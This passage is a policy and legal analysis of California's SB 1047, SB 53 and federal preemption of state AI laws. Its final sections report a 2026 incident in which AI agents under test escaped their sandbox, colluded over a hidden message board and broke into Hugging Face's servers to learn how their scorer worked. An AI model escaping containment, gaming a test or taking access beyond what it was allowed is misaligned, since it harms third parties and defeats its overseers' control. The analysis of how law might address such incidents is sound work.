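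A law that binds both companies can remove the temptation only if breaking it costs more than the $200 million at stake. SB 1047's civil penalties would usually have been far smaller, so the Attorney General's power to seek a court order would have mattered more.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety framework, had committed the company to pause development of a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps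 and risk reports.

That is a serious argument against one company pausing alone, but not against a rule that applies to all of them. It also closely matches Wiener's warning about competitive pressure. But the change concerned the most demanding promise a developer can make. Anthropic did not give up testing its models, so the episode is weaker evidence that companies would abandon the less demanding promises that made up most of the overlap with SB 1047.

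Anthropic's change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. But the Seoul text allowed companies to change their approach if they publicly explained why, as Anthropic did. Under SB 1047, Anthropic could also have rewritten its policy and continued training, but it could not legally have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk, however far ahead its competitors were.

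### SB 53 and the accord of 2026

SB 53 comes closer than SB 1047 to making companies' own promises binding. Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote in a September 2025 press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". A large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of its weights and the risks of using its models internally. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law sets no particular standard for these disclosures. But the developer must follow what it publishes or face a civil penalty.

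This approach reduces some of the burdens that SB 1047 would have added to developers' voluntary commitments. Developers keep most of their flexibility, because they can change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption does not cover a failure to follow the framework.

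The drawback of that flexibility is that a developer can weaken its framework whenever following it becomes a competitive disadvantage. A developer could remove a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in its own policy, and the state could require only a published justification.

SB 53 also gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. Suppose one developer commits to 200 attempts at each dangerous task and makes only 150. It has broken the law by violating its own framework. A rival that commits to "appropriate testing" and makes 20 attempts may have complied. SB 1047 partly guarded against this by requiring objective, detailed protocols and directing courts to consider how each one compared with those of similar developers.

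The federal government has since returned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

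An outside audit was one of SB 1047's new requirements in 2024. Legislators removed an audit requirement from a later bill, SB 53, to satisfy its opponents, yet OpenAI and Meta, which opposed SB 1047, have now promised the federal government something similar. This suggests that they can accept an audit, but one they are free to cancel is less of a burden than the compulsory audit in SB 1047 would have been.

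## Should a state or the federal government regulate frontier AI?

Several of SB 1047's opponents said they would accept binding rules for frontier AI if Congress wrote them. That position raises the legal question of whether the Constitution lets a state regulate models that people build and use across the country. It also raises two policy questions: whether a state knows enough about weapons and hacking to do the job, and whether a state acting alone would do harm even if it had the power and the knowledge.

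### The case for leaving it to Congress

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. It said that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, best left to bodies such as the National Security Council, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies. It also argued that policy everywhere would suffer if states competed with the federal government for the few available experts, and that the choice between open and closed models affects export controls and investment rules, which are federal subjects. OpenAI warned of a "patchwork of state laws" and suggested that states work on bias in hiring, deepfakes, data centres and power plants.

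Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. The letter objected to enforcement by California's Attorney General and a state board, but not to any of the bill's duties in themselves.

Eight House Democrats from California had already urged Newsom to veto the bill, which GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called an unusual step. Four days later, two of them, Lofgren and Eshoo, argued that the state should defer to Congress. They had fought federal attempts to override California's privacy laws and its special status under the Clean Air Act, which lets it set its own vehicle emission standards. But they thought the federal interest in frontier AI was too great for California to set its own rules, partly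 because only the federal government can negotiate with other countries. To prevent weapons attacks, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools an attacker needs. They also pointed out that a model blocked in California could be released in another state and reach Californians over the internet.

Controls on physical tools make sense for pathogens, but they would do little about cyberattacks, which need only a computer. Developers in other states could get around a state law, which is a good reason to prefer a national one, although foreign developers could get around that too. A state law could still achieve something, since most of the leading American developers are based in California.

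### Did California have the expertise?

The best argument for federal control may be one that OpenAI's letter left out, that some of the relevant knowledge is classified. If testers without security clearances ask a model about the design of nuclear weapons, they can check its answers only against public sources. They can't recognise a correct answer that reveals a secret, which is the kind that matters most. Federal scientists with clearances can recognise these answers, and no state can reproduce that advantage.

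SB 1047 would have relied on developers to test their own models rather than requiring state officials to do it, and developers could have asked federal agencies for help. On 29 August 2024, the day the California Senate gave the bill its final approval, the federal AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate the companies' models.

The state's job would have been to write guidance, review protocols and bring lawsuits. Under the enrolled text, the nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to include experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. That expertise was reasonable for approving guidance, especially since the guidance had to be consistent with federal guidance. It would have helped less in a lawsuit over a nuclear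 risk, because the Attorney General might have been unable to obtain or use classified evidence. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle in biology, where much of the worrying information is in published papers, and in cybersecurity, where private companies employ many of the best people.

States also regulate other catastrophic risks. California runs its own programme to prevent accidents at plants that handle hazardous chemicals, and its rules are stricter than the federal ones. Some people with defence experience saw no conflict between the bill and national security. Its supporters included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence, according to a press release from Wiener reproduced by Longterm Wiki.

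### California's reasons for going first

Wiener told Lofgren that, apart from the law against TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation since the days of floppy disks. It had not passed a general privacy law or a net neutrality law, which would require internet providers to treat all traffic alike. California had passed laws on both in 2018.

Wiener wrote California's net neutrality law, which survived a federal challenge. The Justice Department sued the state on the day the governor signed the law and dropped the case in 2021. Internet providers also sued, but in 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, declined to block the law. The court reasoned that the Federal Communications Commission had given up its own power to impose such rules and so could not stop a state from imposing them.

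Gandhi added that members of Congress who disliked SB 1047 could pass a federal law to override it. Section 22609 of the bill made it inapplicable "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", but this changed nothing, because the Constitution already makes federal law supreme. A separate exception for conflicting federal contracts did have a legal effect. For example, if a defence agency's contract had required a developer to keep certain tests secret, the contract would have prevailed over a duty in the bill to publish them.

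Gandhi's reassurance is weaker than it sounds, because a Congress too divided to pass its own AI law would probably also have been too divided to override a bad one from California. Gridlock was a good reason for the state to act, but it also made the federal government unlikely to correct the state's mistakes, so California had reason to be careful.

### The Commerce Clause

In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it interfered with interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

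Courts almost always strike down state laws that favour local businesses over outsiders. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), they uphold a law that treats both alike unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state, mainly so that the boxes would advertise Arizona. The grower would have had to build a packing plant costing about $200,000, and the Supreme Court struck the order down.

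The firm called SB 1047's burdens "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil", because federal law already makes it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. But those laws punish the attacker, while the bill addressed carelessness by developers. They also do little to deter a terrorist who expects to die or a hacker who works for a foreign government.

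The firm also cited *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) to show that a majority of the Supreme Court still accepted the *Pike* test. Six of the nine justices did, but the challengers lost. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. The state imports nearly all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The Court upheld the dismissal of the challenge by five votes to four. Four of the five justices in the majority thought the producers had not adequately alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and three of the five thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against the moral benefits that voters wanted. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it has large effects on business in other states.

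### A developer in Texas

Suppose a developer in Texas trains a model for $200 million and sells access to it in California. SB 1047 would have treated this company the same as a Californian rival. Because the law would not have discriminated against out-of-state companies, a court would have applied the *Pike* test.

A developer could argue that SB 1047 would burden it more than California's pork rules burden farmers. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standards and sell the rest elsewhere, but a developer usually serves every customer with the same weights, so California's rules would in practice govern the whole product. This difference is real, but after *Pork Producers* it would not be enough by itself to invalidate the law.

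The court would then have compared costs and benefits. In the break-even calculation earlier, a law that cost $20 million a year had to reduce the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.2 percentage points. *Pike* counts only local benefits, and California has about 12 percent of the country's population. If the damage were spread evenly, California's share would be $1.2 billion, and the reduction needed would be

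$20 million ÷ $1.2 billion = 0.017, or about 1.7 percentage points a year.

This makes the bill look much worse. But a challenger in court would have had to show that the burden was *clearly* excessive, which would have been hard because nobody could measure how far SB 1047 would have reduced the risk. The same uncertainty also made it hard to justify passing the bill.

Andreessen Horowitz also relied on the presumption against extraterritorial reach, under which courts read a state law as governing only conduct inside the state unless the legislature clearly indicated otherwise. The firm concluded that the bill would not bind developers in other states. This conflicts with its Commerce Clause objection, because such a law would put little burden on interstate commerce.

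The presumption would probably not have protected the Texan company's sales to Californians from the bill, but it might have protected the training. California could have compared the bill's pre-training duties to its pork rules, which depend on how farmers in Iowa treated their sows before anyone sold the meat. But the pork law regulates only the sale, while SB 1047 placed duties on the training itself. If the company trained the model in Texas and never offered it to anyone in California, a court would almost certainly have held that the bill did not apply, either under the presumption or because the Constitution required it. In 2015, the Ninth Circuit struck down the part of a California law that required royalties on art Californians sold in other states, but left the rest in force. SB 1047 had a severability clause, so a successful challenge would more likely have narrowed the bill than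 voided it.

### Free speech

Andreessen Horowitz did not make a separate First Amendment argument, although a First Amendment challenge may have been the more serious legal risk. The legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the Constitution protects much of what language models write, largely because users have a right to receive information and to use AI in their own speech. On that view, a law that leads a developer to block answers restricts speech. California could have replied that SB 1047 excluded publicly available information and concerned only help with mass killing and comparable harms.

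The bill's limits on publishing weights also raised a free-speech problem. Federal appeals courts have held that computer code can be speech but have let governments regulate what code does. In 2001, for instance, a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. Weights are numbers that people run but hardly ever read, so California would have had a good argument that it was regulating their function.

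The duty to publish a safety protocol was more open to a First Amendment challenge. Six days after the legislature passed SB 1047, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A safety protocol differs from those reports because it mostly describes engineering and testing. But a developer could have objected to publishing its judgement of how likely its model was to help cause a catastrophe, because that judgement is not a plain fact like a calorie count. SB 53, which consists largely of disclosure duties, is open to the same objection.

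### Did Congress act?

When Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren said that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance", according to the House Science Committee Democrats. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation then wrote to the members of Congress who had asked for the veto, urging them to pass national versions of the provisions they had praised, such as whistleblower protections, MacKenzie reports in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

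By early December 2026, 26 months after the veto, Congress had enacted no comparable law. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which OpenAI had cited in 2024 as a federal measure. The three bills that OpenAI endorsed in its letter would have backed the AI Safety Institute, given researchers access to computing power and paid for AI education. None of them would have put duties like SB 1047's on developers, and all three expired when the 118th Congress ended.

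Republican leaders in Washington worked harder on stopping state laws. In 2025, they put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. Some of California's House members opposed it (Office of Rep. Matsui, *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues Opposing AI Moratorium Reconciliation Bill*), as did state legislators in a letter quoted in *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). The legislators conceded that a patchwork of state rules was undesirable but argued that the moratorium might violate the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states. They cited *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order state legislatures to refrain from passing laws. Congress can still regulate companies directly and override state rules that interfere with federal law, but a moratorium with no federal rules behind it comes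 closer to the kind of order that *Murphy* forbids. The courts never had to decide the question, because the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, head of the Electronic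 Privacy Information Center, who replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

Butler is right that an order cannot repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. The net neutrality ruling also suggests an agency can't displace state rules on a subject it has no power to regulate itself. But no court has ruled on the administration's theory as it applies to AI. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems, but Colorado replaced it with a milder law in May 2026, before any ruling.

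The administration has also had some success without going to court. In February 2026, the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill written by Republican Doug Fiefia that resembled SB 53. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

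Congress eventually began to write its own rules. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). That month, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

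OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, which is consistent with what it told Wiener in 2024. In November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters seem to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI, but that it is unclear what form any action will take and that states may move faster.

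A federal law is more likely now than it was in 2024, but Lofgren's statement was a poor prediction of what followed the veto. In September 2024, California was in effect choosing between a state law and no binding law for at least two years. This considerably weakens the argument for deferring to Congress, although it does not show that SB 1047 was the right state law.

### Did a patchwork appear?

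Measured by the number of state AI laws, the prediction of a patchwork was correct. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It also estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Both the bill count and the savings estimate cover state AI laws of every kind, so neither measures the cost of having several states regulate frontier developers.

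The state laws to compare for those developers are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, borrows much of SB 53, including the threshold of 10^26 operations and the revenue test of $500 million. SB 315 adds compulsory audits.

| Duty | State rules | What a developer in all three states has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California and New York require one, with similar contents | Write one framework that covers both lists |
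| Report serious incidents | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York: 72 hours | Meet the shortest deadline and report to more than one agency |
| Get an independent audit | Illinois requires it; SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not | Hire an auditor |
| Protect whistleblowers | California has special rules for frontier developers | Apply the same policy to all staff |
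| Register with the state | New York requires it | File the forms |

None of these duties makes it illegal to comply with another. If thieves steal a model's weights and nobody's life is in danger, a developer that reports the theft to both California and New York within 72 hours meets both deadlines. It has to file more forms and track small differences in definitions, which is inconvenient but manageable for a company with $500 million in revenue.

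State laws can conflict more seriously. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect or keep to do it. The example is fair but comes from a different area of law. Schruers also worried that states would define AI products differently, but the shared thresholds have so far limited that problem for frontier models.

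SB 1047 would have caused more trouble than the laws that states later passed. A developer can comply with several states' disclosure rules at once, but a ban on releasing a model depends on a judgement of its risk, and states could judge the same model differently. If New York had copied SB 1047, a judge there might have found a model's risk acceptable while a Californian judge found it unreasonable. A developer that wanted to publish the weights would have had to follow the Californian ruling, because anyone can download published weights anywhere. The strictest state would have decided for the whole country, including people who could not vote in its elections. This is the strongest form of the patchwork objection, but OpenAI's letter did not make it, and it applies much less to SB 53.

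### What a federal law would leave to the states

A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more, or a floor, which lets them demand more. The FRONTIER Act as introduced set something like a ceiling in its three areas. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that switches to "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would still apply.

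A federal floor would protect California's law, but it would not give companies the single set of rules they want. Somebody would also have to decide which laws are "more protective". If the federal law required a report within 72 hours and a state required a much more detailed one within 15 days, each would be stricter in one respect. Butler would address this by having Congress match the strongest state protections, which would leave states little reason to add their own. Fiefia would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave matters such as children's safety and fraud to the states. OpenAI proposed a similar division in 2024. But Fiefia wrote a frontier safety bill for Utah because Congress had not acted, and he objects to freezing state law for three years, which he calls "a lifetime in AI".

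The ceiling in the introduced version might also, oddly, have stopped a state from requiring an audit while still letting it forbid a release, which is more intrusive and more likely to cause conflict between states. SB 1047's published protocol, audits and incident reports fall within the three areas closed to new state rules, but its duty of reasonable care and ban on unreasonably risky releases do not obviously fall within any of them.

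The Clean Air Act, which Lofgren and Eshoo cited with approval, offers a better design. It lets California seek federal permission to set its own vehicle standards, and other states can adopt either those or the federal ones, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. Congress could do the same for frontier AI, letting one state experiment with stricter duties without making developers follow fifty different sets.

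## Would the amended bill have reduced catastrophic risk?

By late August 2024, some of SB 1047's supporters feared that the amendments had left the bill unable to make anyone safer.

The bill could have lowered the risk of a catastrophe in six ways, each of which depended on conditions that a statute can't guarantee.

| Mechanism | How it could lower risk | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Developers take more care because a disaster would cost them money | They think a disaster is possible, expect a court to trace it to them, and have enough to lose |
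| Disclosure | Outsiders read safety protocols and criticise weak ones | The published parts are detailed, and developers care about the criticism |
| Audit | An outsider finds lapses that the developer missed or hid | The auditor is competent and willing to displease the company that pays it |
| Whistleblowing | Employees warn the state about dangers that managers ignore | Someone inside notices in time, and the state acts on the warning |
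| Incident reports | The Attorney General learns of a failure before a worse one follows | Developers recognise the incident, and the state has people who understand the report |
| Court orders | A judge makes a developer fix a fault or stop | The Attorney General finds out early enough and can persuade the judge |

Employees matter because outsiders know so little. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its June analysis of the bill with a letter from current and former employees of leading AI companies, who complained that the companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew about the risks. SB 1047 would have protected people who reported concerns to the state and required developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Developers would have had to send monthly updates to anyone who used the channel and, at least once a quarter,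 show each warning to all directors and officers except those whose conduct it concerned. That would have made it harder for a manager to suppress a warning, though a quarter is a long time to wait if a model is already misbehaving.

### Anthropic's case for deterrence

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if the legislature amended it. It objected mainly to the July text's pre-harm enforcement, which let the state seek large penalties from a company whose safety protocol fell short, even if no harm had occurred.

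Anthropic thought this approach suited mature industries that already know which precautions work. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A state agency with no experience building models might require the wrong precautions, and the whole industry would then be stuck with them.

Under Anthropic's alternative, a developer would have to publish a protocol, follow it and tell the truth about it, but the state would not judge the contents in advance. After a catastrophe, a court would consider whether the protocol had fallen short of best practice and whether that had contributed to the harm. If both were true, the developer would share liability even if somebody else had carried out the attack. Anthropic expected this to appeal to honest sceptics, who could ignore risks they didn't believe in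 "at their own peril".

A disaster would mostly harm people other than the developer. A developer that thinks a disaster is impossible also thinks it will never be liable for one, so it has no reason to spend money on prevention. Deterrence therefore works best on companies that are already worried. Anthropic's point about regulators still matters, because a mistaken rule would bind careful developers as well as careless ones.

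The August amendments gave Anthropic some of what it asked for.

| Anthropic's request | Did the enrolled text include it? |
|---|---|
| Before harm, act only over dishonesty, a missing or ignored protocol, or an imminent catastrophe | Partly: most fines need harm, theft or a threat, but court orders can enforce the whole bill |
| Leave the protocol's contents to the developer | Partly: the bill lists what it must cover, and the developer chooses the details |
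| Count the protocol's quality when judging reasonable care | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but another agency writes binding rules for auditors |
| Drop the rules on uniform pricing for computing and models | Yes |
| Drop identity checks on customers of large computing clusters | No |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | No |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | No |

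On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway" between its own version and the original. It now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It particularly valued the requirement that companies adopt a protocol and be honest about it. It remained worried that the old approach might return indirectly, because the Attorney General could still seek court orders before any harm occurred and auditors had to check compliance with the duty of reasonable care.

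### Had the amendments hollowed out the bill?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, thought the legislature had conceded too much. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, he complained that the state could now use the bill only after something very bad had happened. He quoted the technology ethicist Carissa Véliz's summary that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

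The Attorney General could still have sought a court order under the amended bill, a power that Marcus thought had been removed and that Anthropic complained about to Newsom. Marcus was closer to right about fines, which the amendments had narrowed. He also feared that companies worth billions of dollars would easily defeat the "reasonable care" standard in court, or would gamble on years of litigation.

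Marcus still wanted Newsom to sign, because the bill might make even one company think harder about what it was doing. He quoted Ramakrishnan, who told him that tort law can't deter people who don't know that it applies to them. On this view, much of the bill's value lay in making people aware of a duty they already had.

Mowshowitz defended the amended bill on different grounds, because he thought transparency was the main thing it added to existing law. Outsiders could read a weak protocol, criticise it and put pressure on the company, and in a serious case the Attorney General could go to court. He joked that the bill's bare definition of a protocol would let Meta file one saying that it laughed at safety, but the bill's other requirements, such as a testing procedure, would have ruled that out. Under Anthropic's July proposal, Meta could have published such a protocol and broken no law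 until a catastrophe occurred, so the legislature had kept more control over developers than Anthropic wanted.

The amendments did not satisfy opponents either. Lofgren and Eshoo welcomed the "additional flexibility and clarity" but still saw substantial problems with the bill's basic design.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson supported the bill just after finishing two years at OpenAI, which opposed it. His *In Support of SB 1047* argued that the bill did "remarkably little" but was worth passing anyway. He thought it would matter most if AI became dangerous gradually, giving governments time to respond in steps. Against a sudden danger, he wrote, the bill would be like tissue paper in front of a tank. This limit applies to most of the mechanisms in the first table, since an annual audit, a quarterly report to directors or a lawsuit can help only if there is time to act on it.

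A commenter on Aaronson's post argued that the bill might make AI less safe by making every safety plan alike. A company's best defence in court would be that it had done what everyone else did, so developers would copy one another and fail in the same way.

The worry about developers all using the same safety test is reasonable, but uniformity also has advantages. Suppose five developers build equally dangerous models, and each uses a test that misses the danger one time in five. If the tests fail independently, the chance that at least one developer misses the danger is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent. If all five use the same test, the chance is 20 percent, though in that case all five miss it. The shared test is therefore safer when a single unsafe release is enough to cause a disaster. It becomes worse if it stops anyone from looking for a better test. The bill gave developers some reason to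 keep looking, because a court could count a superior protocol in their favour.

### What would the penalties have deterred?

The bill capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training, or $10 million for a $100 million training run and $100 million for a $1 billion run. Where the bill defined critical harm by a dollar amount, the threshold was $500 million, 50 times the maximum first-violation penalty for the smaller run.

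Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $1 billion disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. It prevents $10 million of expected damage a year, so it is worth buying. The table shows what a developer that went without it could expect to lose each year, assuming that it pays only for disasters that the safeguard would have prevented. Each figure is

0.01 × the chance that a court holds the developer liable × the amount it then pays.

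| What the developer would pay | Expected annual loss if liability is certain | If the chance of liability is one in four |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million penalty | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| $100 million penalty | $1 million | $250,000 |
| $100 million penalty and $1 billion in damages | $11 million | $2.75 million |
| The same, with $2 billion in punitive damages | $31 million | $7.75 million |
| Everything it owns, if that is $400 million | $4 million | $1 million |

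The penalties alone would not have persuaded this developer to spend $5 million, and damages would have done so only if it expected to lose in court nearly half the time.

Victims could already claim those damages under existing law, so the bill would have added to deterrence only through the penalty and, more importantly, by changing the odds in court. Suppose the protocol, audit reports and test records that the bill required had raised the chance of proving liability from one in four to one in two. The expected cost of the damages would then have doubled from $2.5 million to $5 million a year, while the $100 million penalty would have added only $500,000. Better records could also clear a careful developer, which would strengthen its incentive to be careful.

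Punitive damages could make up for a low chance of liability, but courts award them sparingly. The bill relied on California's general rule, which requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. A developer that ignored a warning from its own testers might have to pay them, but one that made an ordinary mistake would not.

Causation could also be hard to prove. An attacker might have used several models and ordinary software, and the developer could argue that the missing safeguard would not have stopped the attack.

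The last row of the table shows how a developer's limited assets weaken deterrence. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. According to Kierans and colleagues, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability at the most insurance it could obtain, which helps victims get paid quickly but doesn't limit the damage an accident can do. SB 1047 set no cap and required no insurance, so a developer could have paid damages only up to the limit of its assets and any insurance it chose to buy.

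Weil's objection to negligence liability applies here too. A developer that buys the safeguard still leaves a 1 percent annual chance of a $1 billion disaster, which is $10 million a year in expected harm that it would not have to pay for.

He also questioned why the penalty depended on the cost of training. A company that spent $1 billion training a fairly harmless model would face a maximum penalty ten times higher than a company that spent $100 million training a dangerous one. Training cost is easy to measure, but it may have little to do with a model's risk.

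Weil's proposal to charge punitive damages for near misses would have met a constitutional obstacle that California could not have removed by redrafting the bill. Suppose a catastrophe would do $50 billion more damage than the developer could pay for, and 100 near misses occur for every catastrophe. Charging $500 million for each near miss would then cover the gap. But if a near miss did only $20 million of damage, the punitive award would be 25 times the compensatory damages, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that few awards of ten times or more are constitutional.

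### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on 21 July. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was commercially available in a more restricted form, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

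OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's August technical report describes agents running code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taking login credentials and downloading four private code repositories. This would have been a serious crime if a person had done it, but OpenAI reported nothing on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

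The breach makes a good test of SB 1047, provided that both models would have met its thresholds, which outsiders can't confirm.

The California Legislature wrote the cybersecurity duty to protect a model from unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe changes, but here the model was the intruder. A more general duty fits better. It required developers to take reasonable care over "other appropriate measures" to prevent a model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Keeping a hacking model inside its test environment is plainly such a measure if an escape could lead to a catastrophe.

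The written protocol would also have applied, because the bill required it to manage risks during a model's development. But the bill did not specify the conditions for a full shutdown, so OpenAI could have written a protocol under which the early warnings did not justify a shutdown.

The shutdown duty would have required OpenAI to be able to stop every copy it controlled "promptly". OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym test on 20 July. Staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model most responsible. It then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. A developer that needs nine days to find every running copy may lack the ability the bill would have required, though OpenAI might have moved faster if it had decided on a full shutdown at the start.

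The bill's main safeguards probably did not apply to the test. The duties to assess a model and add safeguards, and the ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk, did not cover training or "reasonable evaluation", and ExploitGym was an evaluation. The Attorney General could have argued that the evaluation stopped being reasonable once OpenAI had evidence that its agents were breaking out. The duties to assess and add safeguards might also have begun for both models, because OpenAI's staff had used the research model for "internal research", which might go beyond evaluation, and the company had already released GPT-5.6 Sol to customers. Even then, the ban on use would not have covered a reasonable test.

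This exemption is reasonable because nobody can measure what a model can do if its safeguards block the attempt. But OpenAI concluded that the guardrails in its commercial products would have identified the breach as unsafe. A better rule would have let developers switch off a model's refusals during a test while requiring them to keep monitoring its actions.

### When would the 72 hours have started?

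The July attack was probably reportable under the bill, which did not exempt evaluations from the duty to report incidents. The attack involved a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of controls, both of which the bill listed. To be reportable, an incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm. The attack seems to have met that test, because agents that hold administrator access to another company's systems can do more damage than agents in a sealed environment. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot", though OpenAI could have replied that a warning reveals a risk without increasing it.

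The amended bill would have given a developer 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, or after learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that one had occurred. It is hard to tell when OpenAI knew enough to start that period, because its report gives several possible dates. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July.

| What OpenAI's staff learned in 2026 | Report due after 72 hours | Report due after 15 days |
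|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: an agent was using a message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: agents were scanning the internal network and using a software store to get around it | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: someone or something had taken administrator control of that software store | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: the agents were probably behind the Hugging Face breach | 23 July | 4 August |

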